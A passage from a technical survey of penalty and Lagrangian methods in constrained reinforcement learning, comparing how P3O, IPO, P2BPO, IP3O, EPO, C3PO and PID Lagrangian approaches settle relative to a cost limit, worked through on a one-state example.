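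Every factor is above $\lambda^*$, so without noise the cost would settle at the limit in every row. With noise, a factor only slightly above $\lambda^*$ leaves a violation even though the penalty is exact. Such a penalty must be active most of the time to balance the reward, so the cost is usually above the limit. With a factor of 20, the penalty needs to be active only a tenth of the time, so the agent stays well below the limit.

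A large $\kappa$ in effect makes the limit stricter. At $\kappa=20$, the agent loses about $2\times1.28\sigma=2.56\sigma$ of reward. Its updates are also uneven. In nine out of ten, the reward gradient pushes the cost up with a strength of 2, and in the tenth, the penalty pushes the cost down with a net strength of 18.

In the one-state problem, where the limit is 0.2 and $\lambda^*=1$, the agent can lose over 40% of the available reward. With 30 episodes per batch, the penalty is on when the agent goes fast in at least seven of them. For $\kappa=20$, this has to happen in 5% of batches, so $p=0.115$ and the agent earns 0.115 instead of 0.2. With 300 episodes per batch, $p$ would settle at about 0.17. Because $\sigma$ shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, halving the safety margin takes about four times as many episodes.

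### Does this caution appear in practice?

Costs in navigation tasks vary enough for the effect to matter. In Tetteh and Fleming's CPO runs on PointGoal1, the mean cost was 19 and the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, which implies a standard deviation of at least 40 per episode. An average over 30 episodes would then have a standard deviation of at least 7.3. If $\lambda^*$ were a tenth of $\kappa$, the cost would settle at about 16 or lower under a limit of 25. That is close to the 17.1 that Milosevic and colleagues measured for P3O on PointGoal, but the ratio of $\lambda^*$ to $\kappa$ is unknown, so the match could be a coincidence.

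P3O's own experiments show a smaller safety margin. In Gather, where the limit is 0.5 bombs per episode, the same ratio and Poisson noise would put the cost at about 0.37, but Zhang and colleagues measured 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.61. On AntCircle, the cost was 46 against a limit of 50.

The KL limit may explain this, because it breaks the assumption that the size of an update is proportional to its gradient. Suppose that every update in the one-state problem is large enough to reach the KL limit. The steps up and down are then about equally long, however large $\kappa$ is, so the penalty is on in about half of the updates and the cost settles near the cost limit. P3O's loss can also switch the penalty off during an update, once the surrogate predicts that the cost has fallen far enough. Both mechanisms make the policy less cautious at large $\kappa$, but its cost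 can still swing above and below the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such swings for most of the methods it compared and attributes them to oscillations in the loss near the cost limit.

### Why one value can work for many tasks

A short argument shows why P3O's fixed $\kappa=20$ with normalized advantages can work even though $\lambda^*$ differs from task to task.

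Suppose the agent can use any policy and has reached the constrained optimum. That policy also maximizes $J_R-\lambda^*J_C$, so no action it uses can be better than another in the same state once cost is priced at $\lambda^*$. Every sampled action therefore satisfies

$$A_R(s,a)=\lambda^*A_C(s,a),$$

and the standard deviations of the advantages satisfy $\sigma_R=\lambda^*\sigma_C$. In the original units, the normalized factor $\kappa\,\sigma_R/\sigma_C$ therefore equals $\kappa\lambda^*$. The penalty is then exact for any $\kappa$ above 1, whatever the task, and $\kappa=20$ leaves a twentyfold margin.

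In real training the advantages are estimates, and noise in them can shrink or widen this margin. If costs are rare, noise could make the measured $\sigma_C$ five times its true value, which would shrink the margin from twenty to four. Noise in the reward advantages makes the penalty stronger than intended. A network that can't represent the best policy may also need a larger factor. Normalization therefore removes the units of reward and cost from the choice of $\kappa$, but the choice still depends somewhat on the task.

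The argument doesn't apply to OmniSafe's version of P3O, which doesn't divide cost advantages by their standard deviation, $\sigma_C$. With normalized reward advantages and under the same ideal conditions, the penalty factor has to exceed $1/\sigma_C$, so a value of 20 is enough if $\sigma_C$ is 0.1 but too small if it is 0.02.

### Raising the factor during training

P3O's alternative multiplies $\kappa$ by $\rho$ after every gradient step, so the designer needs a cap that is certain to exceed $\lambda^*$ but doesn't need to know $\lambda^*$ itself.

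How long the factor stays small depends on $\rho$ and on whether $\kappa$ is reset to its starting value before each policy update, which the printed algorithm doesn't specify. With $\rho=1.01$, $\kappa$ grows from 1 to 20 in about 300 gradient steps. If each policy update takes 40 steps and $\kappa$ is never reset, it reaches 20 during the eighth of about 333 updates. If the cap is 20, the schedule is then the same as a fixed factor of 20 for the rest of the run. The schedule never lowers the factor in response to the results, so it can correct a penalty that is too weak but not one that is too strong.

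Milosevic and colleagues increase $\kappa$ more evenly. C3PO, their penalty method with a moving threshold, uses $\kappa=30$ and a linear schedule. They recommend this schedule when only the final policy has to be safe. If such a schedule started at zero and ended at 30, $\kappa$ would stay below $\lambda^*=2$ for the first fifteenth of the run. During that time the limit would have little effect on the agent, which could learn the task but would commit more violations.

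Some indirect evidence supports starting with a low penalty factor. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) varied a penalty parameter in offline learning across ten tasks. After 500,000 training steps, the mean score was 56 with a value of 0.1 and 42 with a value of 1. After three million steps, the mean score had fallen to 44 with 0.1 and risen to 58 with 1. This result may not transfer to P3O, because the constraints in that work apply to value estimates rather than safety costs, and the parameter also sets the step size of the multipliers.

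### Is the penalty factor easy to tune?

Zhang and colleagues describe $\kappa$ as P3O's only additional hyperparameter and call it easy to tune. In their sensitivity test, results were stable over a wide range of values. Belouadah and colleagues disagree, writing that penalty factors need careful tuning, often to large values, and that a poor choice leads to excessive caution or persistent constraint violations.

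The noise calculation suggests that both can be right. Raising $\kappa$ from 20 to 200 in the table lowers the settling point by only about one standard deviation, so a test that starts well above $\lambda^*$ will find little sensitivity to $\kappa$. Lowering it from 4 to 2.5 moves the cost by almost as much, and below 2 the penalty fails, so a wide range of good values is of limited use to a designer who doesn't know where it begins.

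Results also vary a lot between tasks when the penalty factor stays the same. In tests by Milosevic and colleagues, P3O's recommended settings produced final costs between 4.2 and 40.9 on eight tasks with the same limit of 25, and two of the eight exceeded it. Some of this spread may come from the tasks, since a limit doesn't bind equally in all of them.

Belouadah and colleagues ran P3O only with $\kappa=20$, so they didn't test their criticism directly. They also used OmniSafe, where that value has a different meaning than in the original algorithm. Their own method replaces $\kappa$ with a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which controls how quickly the agent corrects a violation. They chose 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, and they acknowledge that the best value depends on the task. A rule that adjusts $\alpha$ automatically controlled costs about as well but didn't consistently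 improve the reward.

No independent sweep of P3O's $\kappa$ from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist, but several recent papers vary similar parameters in other methods:

- *PPO-EAL* (2026) adds a squared penalty to a learned multiplier. Its theory requires a sufficiently large penalty factor, but the experiments use a small one because training is smoother. A test on a four-legged robot multiplied that factor by up to 100, and the paper warns that larger values may require retuning another setting of the multiplier update.
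- *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) varied a penalty weight from 100 to 1,000. Feasibility did not improve steadily with the weight, although the test used only one random seed.
- *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) found its method fairly robust to a parameter called $\tau$, but more sensitive on harder tasks. Larger values raised both reward and cost.
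- *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried penalty coefficients of 1, 2.5, 10 and 25, again with constraints on value estimates. Only 2.5 succeeded on all three tasks. On one puzzle task, the success rate was 93% at 2.5 and zero at 10.

These parameters are not interchangeable with $\kappa$, and the last result is much harsher than any in the P3O paper. Still, these results make it risky to assume that a larger penalty is always safer, or that a value chosen on an easy task will work on a hard one.

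A designer can get a rough estimate of $\lambda^*$ from the training log by multiplying $\kappa$ by the share of updates in which the penalty is on, once training has settled. This relies on the assumptions of the noise calculation. If $\kappa=20$ and the penalty is on in 10% of updates, the estimate is 2, and a smaller factor might recover some reward. If the penalty is on in nearly every update, the factor is probably too small, or no policy the network can represent meets the constraint. The estimate is unreliable when the KL limit cuts most updates short, because the share then stays near one half for a wide range of factors.

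## What do other penalty functions do differently?

Other penalty methods replace P3O's hinge with a different function of the cost, or move the point at which it starts. Let $x=J_C-d$ be the distance from the limit, which is negative when the policy is feasible, and let $\psi(x)$ be the penalty. Its slope $\psi'(x)$ is the effective multiplier, or weight on the cost gradient. If gradients are exact and each extra unit of cost brings $\lambda^*$ units of reward, training settles where

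$$\psi'(x)=\lambda^* .$$

The hinge can be exact because its slope jumps at the limit. A smooth penalty has only one slope there, so training settles a little above or below the limit unless that slope equals $\lambda^*$. The calculations below show the size of this gap in the one-state problem, where $\lambda^*=1$ and the limit is $p=0.2$.

### Squaring the excess

The quadratic penalty is

$$\psi(x)=\frac{\rho}{2}\max(0,x)^2,\qquad \psi'(x)=\rho\max(0,x).$$

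Here $\rho$ is the penalty factor. Each gradient step changes $p$ in proportion to $1-\rho\max(0,p-0.2)$, which is zero at $p=0.2+1/\rho$. The agent therefore always settles above the limit of 0.2, at 0.30 with $\rho=10$ and at 0.21 with $\rho=100$.

In general the excess is $\lambda^*/\rho$. A designer who knows $\lambda^*$ could cancel it by lowering the limit by the same amount. With $\rho=10$, for example, a nominal limit of 0.1 would produce $p=0.2$. Raising $\rho$ reduces the excess without requiring $\lambda^*$, but it makes training less stable. With $\rho=100$ and any step size above 0.02, each update overshoots the settling point by more than the original error, and the agent keeps crossing the limit.

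With a quadratic penalty, the weight on cost grows with the size of the violation. With $\rho=10$, the weight is 7 at $p=0.9$ and only 0.1 at $p=0.21$, whereas the hinge applies its full weight at both. Some methods, such as that of Belouadah and colleagues, therefore combine a squared excess with a learned multiplier, which can supply the weight that the quadratic term lacks near the limit.

### Penalizing the approach to the limit

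A barrier acts on the other side. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, start from an ideal penalty that is zero for a feasible policy and infinite for an infeasible one. They approximate it with a logarithm:

$$\psi(x)=-\frac{1}{t}\log(-x),\qquad \psi'(x)=\frac{1}{t\,(d-J_C)}.$$

The parameter $t>0$ controls how closely the penalty curve follows the ideal one. In each iteration, IPO collects trajectories with the current policy, computes advantages and constraint values, and takes a gradient step on PPO's clipped reward objective minus this penalty.

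In the one-state problem, the agent settles at $p=0.2-1/t$, which is 0.15 for $t=20$ and 0.18 for $t=50$. $p$ always stays below the limit because the weight on cost grows without bound as $p$ approaches it. At $t=20$, the weight is 1 at $p=0.15$, 5 at $p=0.19$, and 50 at $p=0.199$.

Liu and colleagues prove that with $m$ constraints, the barrier's optimum, if strictly feasible, loses at most $m/t$ of the objective. The proof treats the barrier's weights as Lagrange multipliers. Each weight times its constraint's slack equals $1/t$, so the $m$ products add up to $m/t$. In the one-state problem, the agent gives up exactly $1/t$ of reward, which is the bound for one constraint. But like the proof of P3O's theorem, this proof relies on an unstated assumption of convexity.

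The right $t$ depends on the units of reward. If every reward in the one-state problem were ten times smaller, $\lambda^*$ would be 0.1 and the slack at $t=50$ would be 0.2, so the agent would never go fast. A very large $t$ avoids this loss, but the penalty then becomes steep only so close to the limit that an ordinary update can overshoot the limit. At $t=1000$ and $p=0.1$, the weight on cost is only 0.01. Liu and colleagues found that larger values of $t$ gave higher reward and higher cost but slower convergence, and they suggest a binary search for a good compromise.

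The logarithm is undefined once the policy reaches the limit, so IPO needs a feasible start. Above the limit, the formula for the weight gives a negative value, which would encourage more cost. Noise can cause the same problem for a feasible policy. If the one-state agent has $p=0.15$ and each batch contains 30 episodes, the measured cost is 0.2 or higher in about 29% of batches. An implementation needs a rule for those batches, which the theorem does not provide.

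A barrier suits safe exploration better than a hinge because it discourages cost before a violation occurs. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* therefore adds barrier terms as the policy nears the limit. The paper contrasts this with Lagrangian methods, which correct a violation only after it happens.

### Rounding off the corner of the hinge

The hinge has no derivative exactly at the limit. Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO*, replace it with the softplus function, a smooth curve that approaches the hinge on both sides:

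$$\text{softplus}(x,\beta)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big),\qquad \text{slope}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta x}} .$$

The steepness $\beta$ determines how sharply the curve bends. Dey and colleagues call their barrier permeable because feasible policies also receive some of the penalty. In their example, a robot crosses a grid to collect a treasure and may enter at most two dangerous squares. A path through exactly two is allowed but still incurs a small penalty, while safer paths incur almost none.

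With a penalty factor $\kappa$ in front of the softplus, training settles at

$$J_C=d-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\Big(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda^*}-1\Big).$$

For $\beta=50$ in the one-state problem, $\kappa=20$ gives $p=0.141$ and $\kappa=2$ gives $p=0.2$. Lowering $\kappa$ to 1.1 gives $p=0.246$, which exceeds the limit, although a hinge penalty with the same $\kappa$ would be exact. At $\kappa=1$ the penalty never outweighs the reward, so the agent always goes fast.

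This formula has the same form as the earlier one for a hinge with a noisy cost estimate. The softplus is the average of a hinge whose input contains noise from a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails than the normal. Smoothing therefore makes the policy cautious in the same way noise does. In real training, the cost estimate is already noisy, so the two effects add up.

The objective printed by Dey and colleagues has no factor $\kappa$. They define a penalty parameter that, like the multiplier in Lagrangian methods, rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. This parameter appears in their hinge but not in the softplus objective that replaces it. As printed, the weight on cost is therefore always below 1, and no choice of $\beta$ can enforce a limit whose multiplier is 1 or more. This is consistent with what Milosevic and colleagues suggest,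 that the missing factor may explain P2BPO's high cost. However, in Dey and colleagues' own tests on eight tasks, the final cost was at most two units above the limit of 25, so their code may include the factor.

They also claim that the optimal values of the penalized and constrained problems differ by at most $m\ln 2/\beta$, because the softplus never exceeds the hinge by more than $\ln 2/\beta$. In the one-state problem, the values can be this close even when the penalized policy is unsafe. With $\beta=50$ and no factor, the best penalized policy is $p=1$. It earns 1 and pays a penalty of 0.8, so its score of 0.2 almost equals the constrained optimum, but its cost is five times the limit. If the rewards double, the bound fails, because the penalized score becomes 1.2 and the best feasible reward is only 0.4. The proof shows only that the optimal penalized score can't be much lower than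 the best feasible reward. It doesn't rule out a policy that scores higher by breaking the limit.

Like $t$, the steepness $\beta$ depends on the units of the cost. Dey and colleagues multiply the excess by $1-\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=10$, the slope climbs from 12% to 88% of its maximum as the cost return rises from 20 below the limit to 20 above it. With a limit of 25, the penalty would already affect the agent at a cost of 5. They tried $\beta$ values of 1, 10, 15 and 100 on a humanoid running task. With $\beta=1$, the cost oscillated and the reward stayed low. With $\beta=100$, the cost fluctuated close to the limit, as it does with a hinge. The best balance came from $\beta=10$.

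### Paying the agent to stay below the limit

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proposes IP3O, which gives a feasible policy a small bonus for reducing its cost further. In the paper's example, a robot must reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path runs along the water's edge, where a small disturbance could make the robot fall in. A bonus for low cost draws the robot away from the edge, but too large a bonus would keep it from reaching the rock.

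One function with this property is the leaky ReLU, a hinge with a small constant slope below the limit. The authors reject it because the bonus keeps growing as the cost falls. They choose the CELU function, whose bonus levels off:

$$\text{CELU}(x,\alpha)=\begin{cases}x & x\ge0\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & x<0.\end{cases}$$

The CELU's slope is 1 above the limit and $e^{x/\alpha}$ below it, so the slope shrinks as the policy becomes safer. The total bonus cannot exceed $\alpha$. To update the policy, IP3O computes clipped reward and cost losses as P3O does, passes the cost loss through the CELU, multiplies the result by a factor $\eta$, adds the reward loss, and takes gradient steps on the sum. IP3O behaves like P3O above the limit because the CELU's slope is 1 there.

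Below the limit, the bonus outweighs the reward until the slope has fallen far enough. For $\eta\ge\lambda^*$, training settles at

$$J_C=d-\alpha\ln\frac{\eta}{\lambda^*}.$$

In the one-state problem with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=1$, the constrained optimum ties with every policy with a larger $p$, as it does for a hinge with $\kappa=1$. Raising $\eta$ to 2 moves the best policy to $p=0.131$, and raising it to 20 moves the best policy to $p=0$.

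This contradicts the paper's first theorem, according to which any $\eta\ge\lambda^*$ yields a solution to the constrained problem. The one-state problem satisfies the theorem's conditions, but with $\eta=2$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the loss is −0.231 at $p=0.131$, lower than the −0.2 at the constrained optimum, so minimizing it loses about a third of the reward. The leaky ReLU would have been exact here because, with a factor of 20 and a slope of 0.01 below the limit, the weight on cost jumps from 0.2 to 20 at $p=0.2$, and $\lambda^*=1$ lies between those weights. If the lower weight exceeded $\lambda^*$, the agent would stop going fast altogether.

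The paper's second theorem does allow for a loss. It uses an optional floor on the penalty, which removes the bonus once the slope has fallen to a small number $h$. The cost can then settle no more than $\alpha|\ln h|$ below the limit, or 2.3 units for $\alpha=0.5$ and $h=0.01$. The worst-case error is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\eta\sum_{i=1}^m\left[\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_{C_i}}{1-\gamma}+|\alpha\ln h|\right],$$

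where each $\epsilon$ plays the part of $A_{\max}$ in P3O's bound, separately for the reward and each cost. The terms with $\delta$ are the same kind of error as in that bound, and the last term comes from the bonus. The experiments left out the floor, which amounts to setting $h=0$, and the bound is then infinite.

The effect of the bonus depends on the scale of the costs, because IP3O's cost loss is in units of the cost return. If $\eta$ is twenty times $\lambda^*$, the settling point lies about $3\alpha$ below the limit. The experiments used $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in different groups of tasks, which would put the settling point 0.3, 1.5 and 3 units below a limit of 25. A margin of 0.3 leaves little room for noise, and in the paper's tests on two running robots, $\alpha=0.1$ brought higher reward but frequent violations. Raising $\alpha$ above 0.5 did little to improve safety.

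IPO's barrier acts throughout the feasible region, so the paper is wrong to say that earlier penalty methods, including IPO, act only after a violation. The claim is nearly true of P3O, though its hinge can also respond to a predicted violation.

### Matching the penalty to the size of the violation

*Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* combines the hinge with the quadratic penalty. Its method, EPO, subtracts

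$$\frac{1}{\mu}\Big[\alpha F_+ +(1-\alpha)F_+^2\Big],\qquad F_+=\max(0,F),$$

from the reward objective. Here $F$ is the predicted violation after normalization across the batch, and $\alpha$ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the $\alpha$ in IP3O. The penalty becomes stronger as $\mu$ becomes smaller, so $1/\mu$ plays the part of $\kappa$.

A simple rule chooses the mixture:

| Normalized violation $F$ | Mixing weight $\alpha$ | Weight on the cost gradient |
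|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 1 (hinge only) | $1/\mu$ |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 (equal parts) | $1/\mu$ to $1.5/\mu$ |
| Above 1 | 0 (quadratic only) | More than $2/\mu$ |

After each round of updates, EPO reduces $\mu$ and chooses $\alpha$ again. The quadratic part is guaranteed to reach the constrained optimum only as $\mu$ approaches zero. With the hinge alone, a finite $\mu$ below $1/\lambda^*$ is enough, which is P3O's result with a strict inequality. Near the constraint limit, the rule for $\alpha$ selects the hinge, so in the one-state problem this version settles at $p=0.2$ for any $\mu$ below 1.

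The learned part, the Penalty Metric Network, has two value networks, one for each type of penalty. The hinge network trains on the target $\max(C_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-d,\,0)$ and the quadratic network on the square of the same quantity. It isn't clear from the formula what $V$ is. If $V$ is the hinge network itself, the target subtracts the whole limit at every time step. With step costs of 0 or 1 and a limit of 25, the network would then learn to output zero everywhere. The target makes sense if $V$ is an ordinary estimate of future cost. Even then, it sets negative values to zero in each state separately, so low-cost states can't offset high-cost ones as they can in P3O.

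In practice, EPO doesn't use this kinked penalty either. It replaces $F_+$ with $\ln(1+e^F)$ and multiplies the penalty by $e^F$, a factor that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. With $\alpha=1$, the weight on cost becomes

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\cdot\frac{e^{2F}}{1+e^{F}} .$$

Without normalization, the one-state agent settles at $p=0.2$ for $\mu=0.5$, at 0.13 for $\mu=0.45$, and at 0.05 for $\mu=0.4$. When $\mu$ is below about 0.37, it never goes fast. Normalization would change these values, but the smooth version would still move further into the safe region and lose reward as $\mu$ shrinks. The paper claims only that the policy becomes feasible under this version, which is consistent with the calculation.

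The printed cost term also takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values, whereas P3O takes the maximum. As a result, the printed term stops discouraging a costly action once that action has become much more likely. The minimum may be a misprint.

EPO's error bound is as loose as P3O's, but it still shows a drawback of squaring. The quadratic part squares the possible error of the cost surrogate before multiplying it by $1/\mu$, so it magnifies large errors more than the hinge does.

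In three training runs per method on PointGoal1, the mixture did better than either penalty alone, and the smooth version trained more steadily than the hinge. The paper attributes the first result to faster recovery from large violations. The benefit should be greatest when $1/\mu$ is small, because the cost already dominates the update when $1/\mu$ is large.

### Moving the threshold

C3PO, the method of Milosevic and colleagues, keeps the hinge and moves the point at which the penalty starts. Let $b=d-J_C(\pi_k)$ be the budget that the current policy leaves unused, and let $\mathbb A_C(\pi)$ be the surrogate's prediction of how much a new policy will add to the cost. The penalty for an update is

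$$\kappa\max\big(0,\;\mathbb A_C(\pi)-\min(b,\,w\,b)\big),\qquad 0<w<1.$$

If the current policy is feasible, $b$ is positive and the threshold is $wb$, so the update can use only a fraction $w$ of the remaining budget before it is penalized. If the current policy is infeasible, $b$ is negative and the minimum is $b$, so the penalty is the same as P3O's and covers the whole excess. Setting $w=1$ gives P3O's loss in both cases.

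With the published value of $w=0.05$, a one-state agent that starts at $p=0.05$ has a budget of 0.15 and may use 0.0075 of it in the first update. If it uses its full allowance every time, its policy after $k$ updates is

$$p_k=0.2-0.15\times0.95^k ,$$

which is 0.11 after 10 updates, 0.188 after 50 and 0.199 after 100. The agent approaches the limit from below and, unlike with a barrier at fixed $t$, eventually uses the whole budget. This requires $\kappa$ to exceed the multiplier of each update. C3PO doesn't require a feasible start.

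The fraction $w$ comes from C-TRPO, a trust-region method that includes a logarithmic barrier in its measure of distance between policies. For updates that raise the cost, limiting this barrier distance to $\delta_B$ is equivalent to limiting the share of the budget that one update uses to $w$, where $\delta_B=-w-\ln(1-w)$. For example, $w=0.05$ corresponds to a barrier distance of about 0.0013. C3PO replaces the barrier with an ordinary hinge at the corresponding point. Unlike the barrier, the hinge is also defined for infeasible policies.

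Milosevic and colleagues expect this gradual approach to also improve the final reward. As a barrier method varies the strength of its barrier, the optima trace a curve called the central path, which runs through the feasible region to the constrained optimum. An agent that uses a neural network may get stuck at a poor local optimum on the constraint limit if it reaches the limit early, and staying close to the central path could help avoid this. Milosevic and colleagues support this argument with a sketch and selected training curves, but they don't prove that C3PO avoids such optima.

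Noise can bring back some of the caution that the moving threshold is meant to remove. Suppose the estimate of the budget has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and every update reaches its threshold exactly. The agent uses only a twentieth of a positive estimate but corrects all of a negative one, so the steps balance only if the average cost is a little over $1\sigma$ below the limit. With $w=1$, they would balance at the limit.

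C3PO limits how much of the cost budget an update may use, but its final cost can still exceed the limit. In experiments by Milosevic and colleagues, it exceeded the limit of 25 on two of eight tasks, with a final cost of 37.9 on PointGoal and 53.4 on CarButton. Restricting updates this way doesn't help if the surrogate underestimates the cost, or if gradient training can't make an infeasible policy feasible.

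### The penalties side by side

The comparison below assumes exact gradients, a penalty strong enough to balance the reward, and a problem in which the hinge is exact.

| Method | Shape of the penalty | Exact at a finite weight? | Side of the limit | Needs a feasible start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Hinge at the limit | Yes | Settles at the limit, from either side | No |
| Quadratic penalty | Square of the excess | No | Above | No |
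| IPO | Logarithmic barrier | No | Below | Yes |
| P2BPO, with a factor $\kappa$ | Smoothed hinge | Only if $\kappa=2\lambda^*$ | Below for a larger $\kappa$, above for a smaller one | No |
| IP3O | Hinge above the limit, fading bonus below it | No | Below | No |
| EPO, in theory | Hinge for small violations, square for large ones | Yes | Settles at the limit | No |
| EPO, in practice | Smoothed version with a growing weight | Only at one value of $\mu$ | Below when $\mu$ is small | No |
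| C3PO | Hinge that starts at a fraction of the remaining budget | Yes, for each update's own limit | Approaches from below after a feasible start | No |

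## How does a penalty compare with a learned Lagrange multiplier?

A hinge penalty needs a factor $\kappa$ above the unknown multiplier $\lambda^*$. Lagrangian methods learn the weight during training instead. They solve the problem

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

For an infeasible policy, the inner minimum is minus infinity, because a larger $\lambda$ always lowers the value. For a feasible policy, the minimum is $J_R(\pi)$, so the outer maximization picks the best feasible policy. Training works on the reversed problem, where the inner step maximizes over policies and the outer step minimizes over $\lambda$. The two problems have the same value when the duality gap is zero.

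The hinge penalty is a special case. If $\lambda$ may only range from 0 to $\kappa$, the inner minimum sets it to $\kappa$ above the limit and to zero below it, which gives

$$\min_{0\le\lambda\le\kappa}\Big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\Big]=J_R(\pi)-\kappa\max\big(0,J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The penalized objective already contains the solution to the inner optimization over $\lambda$. A penalty method therefore solves that problem completely at every step, while a Lagrangian method changes $\lambda$ a little at a time.

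### The PPO-Lagrangian updates

PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei published in 2019, is the usual baseline. After each batch it takes PPO steps along the reward gradient minus $\lambda$ times the cost gradient. It also updates the multiplier by

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta_\lambda\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta_\lambda$ is the multiplier's learning rate. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C-d)$, so this is a gradient step that lowers the Lagrangian.

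The multiplier takes time to grow. Belouadah and colleagues start it at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035. If the cost stays 10 above its limit, the plain update rule adds 0.35 per update, so on a task with $\lambda^*=2$ the multiplier needs about six updates to become large enough to offset the reward gradient. Until then, the cost may keep rising.

### Why the cost overshoots

In the one-state problem, the reward and cost both equal $p$, the limit is 0.2 and $\lambda^*=1$. Suppose each update measures the cost, adds the excess to $\lambda$ (so $\eta_\lambda=1$), and then changes $p$ by $0.1(1-\lambda)$. Starting from $p=0.1$ and $\lambda=0$, the run goes as follows.

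| Update | Cost $p$ | Multiplier $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 1.88 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 1.49 |
| 18 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 22 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 27 | 0.40 | 1.14 |

The cost is already 0.3 when the multiplier $\lambda$ first rises above zero. The cost peaks at update 6, once $\lambda$ has passed 1, but $\lambda$ keeps climbing because the cost is still above the limit. When the cost returns to the limit, $\lambda$ is about 2, twice the correct value, and it drives $p$ down to zero. After that, the cost swings between roughly 0 and 0.4 every 20 updates without settling.

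While $\lambda$ and $p$ stay within their bounds and the steps are small, the quantity $\eta_\lambda(p-0.2)^2+\eta(\lambda-1)^2$ hardly changes, where $\eta$ is the policy's step size. If the cost reaches the limit while the multiplier is still at $\lambda_0$, the peak excess is therefore about

$$|\lambda^*-\lambda_0|\,\sqrt{\eta/\eta_\lambda}.$$

This gives 0.32 for the run above. Starting at $\lambda_0=0.5$ would halve it, and dividing $\eta_\lambda$ by four would double it. A faster multiplier helps here, but convergence proofs have relied on a multiplier that moves more slowly than the policy, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

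They trace the oscillation to the form of the update, using an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988. Take a policy with one parameter $\theta$, a reward loss $f(\theta)$ and a cost excess $g(\theta)$, and let training run in continuous time, with dots for time derivatives. Gradient descent gives $\dot\theta=-f'-\lambda g'$, and the multiplier follows $\dot\lambda=\alpha g$. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second produces

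$$\ddot\theta+(f''+\lambda g'')\,\dot\theta+\alpha\,g\,g'=0.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy towards the limit, and the middle term acts as friction, which comes entirely from the curvature of the reward loss and the cost. In the one-state problem both are linear in $p$, so there is no friction and the swings continue. A task with enough curvature of the right sign would damp them.

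### Treating the multiplier as a controller

The ordinary multiplier update is what control engineers call an integral controller, because it adds up past errors. An integral controller responds late, since the sum is largest only after the error has lasted for some time. Stooke and colleagues show this characteristic lag on a simulated button-pressing task with a cost limit of 200, where the multiplier's curve is a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. The same lag appears in the table, where the cost peaks at update 6 and $\lambda$ at about update 10.

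Their remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral. In the form that Belouadah and colleagues give, with $\Delta_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d$, the multiplier is

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\Delta_k+K_I\sum_{t\le k}\Delta_t+K_D\max(0,\Delta_k-\Delta_{k-1})\Big).$$

The proportional term responds to the current excess and is zero when there is none. In the spring equation, it adds the nonnegative quantity $\beta(g')^2$ to the friction, where $\beta$ is the term's strength. With $K_I=1$, $K_P=5$ and $K_D=0$, the one-state run peaks at 0.36 instead of 0.52 and is within 0.01 of the limit by update 15.

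The derivative term pushes $\lambda$ up when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. If the cost climbs from 15 to 20 under a limit of 25, this term pushes $\lambda$ up while the proportional term pushes it down. Stooke and colleagues warn that anticipating the cost in this way can make the system unstable. The method also rescales the policy objective by $1/(1+\lambda)$, so a large multiplier changes the balance between reward and cost without inflating the gradient.

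*Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) address a related problem, which limits the probability of an unsafe state. Both treat the penalty method as purely proportional control and combine it with integral control. The proportional description fits the quadratic penalty and explains why it settles above the limit, since proportional control generally leaves a constant error. The integral term removes this error.

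P3O's hinge is either fully on or off, like a thermostat. In the one-state problem with the same step size of 0.1 and $\kappa=2$, the cost rises to 0.3 and then alternates between 0.2 and 0.3. With $\kappa=20$, the cost cycles through 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because each penalized step returns it to zero. In P3O, clipping and the KL limit would make that drop smaller. Either way, the cost exceeds the limit by at most one step, and this excess shrinks in proportion to the step size. The multiplier's overshoot shrinks only with the square root of the policy's step size, and it doesn't shrink at all if $\eta_\lambda$ falls by the same factor.

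### APPO: a multiplier with a quadratic penalty

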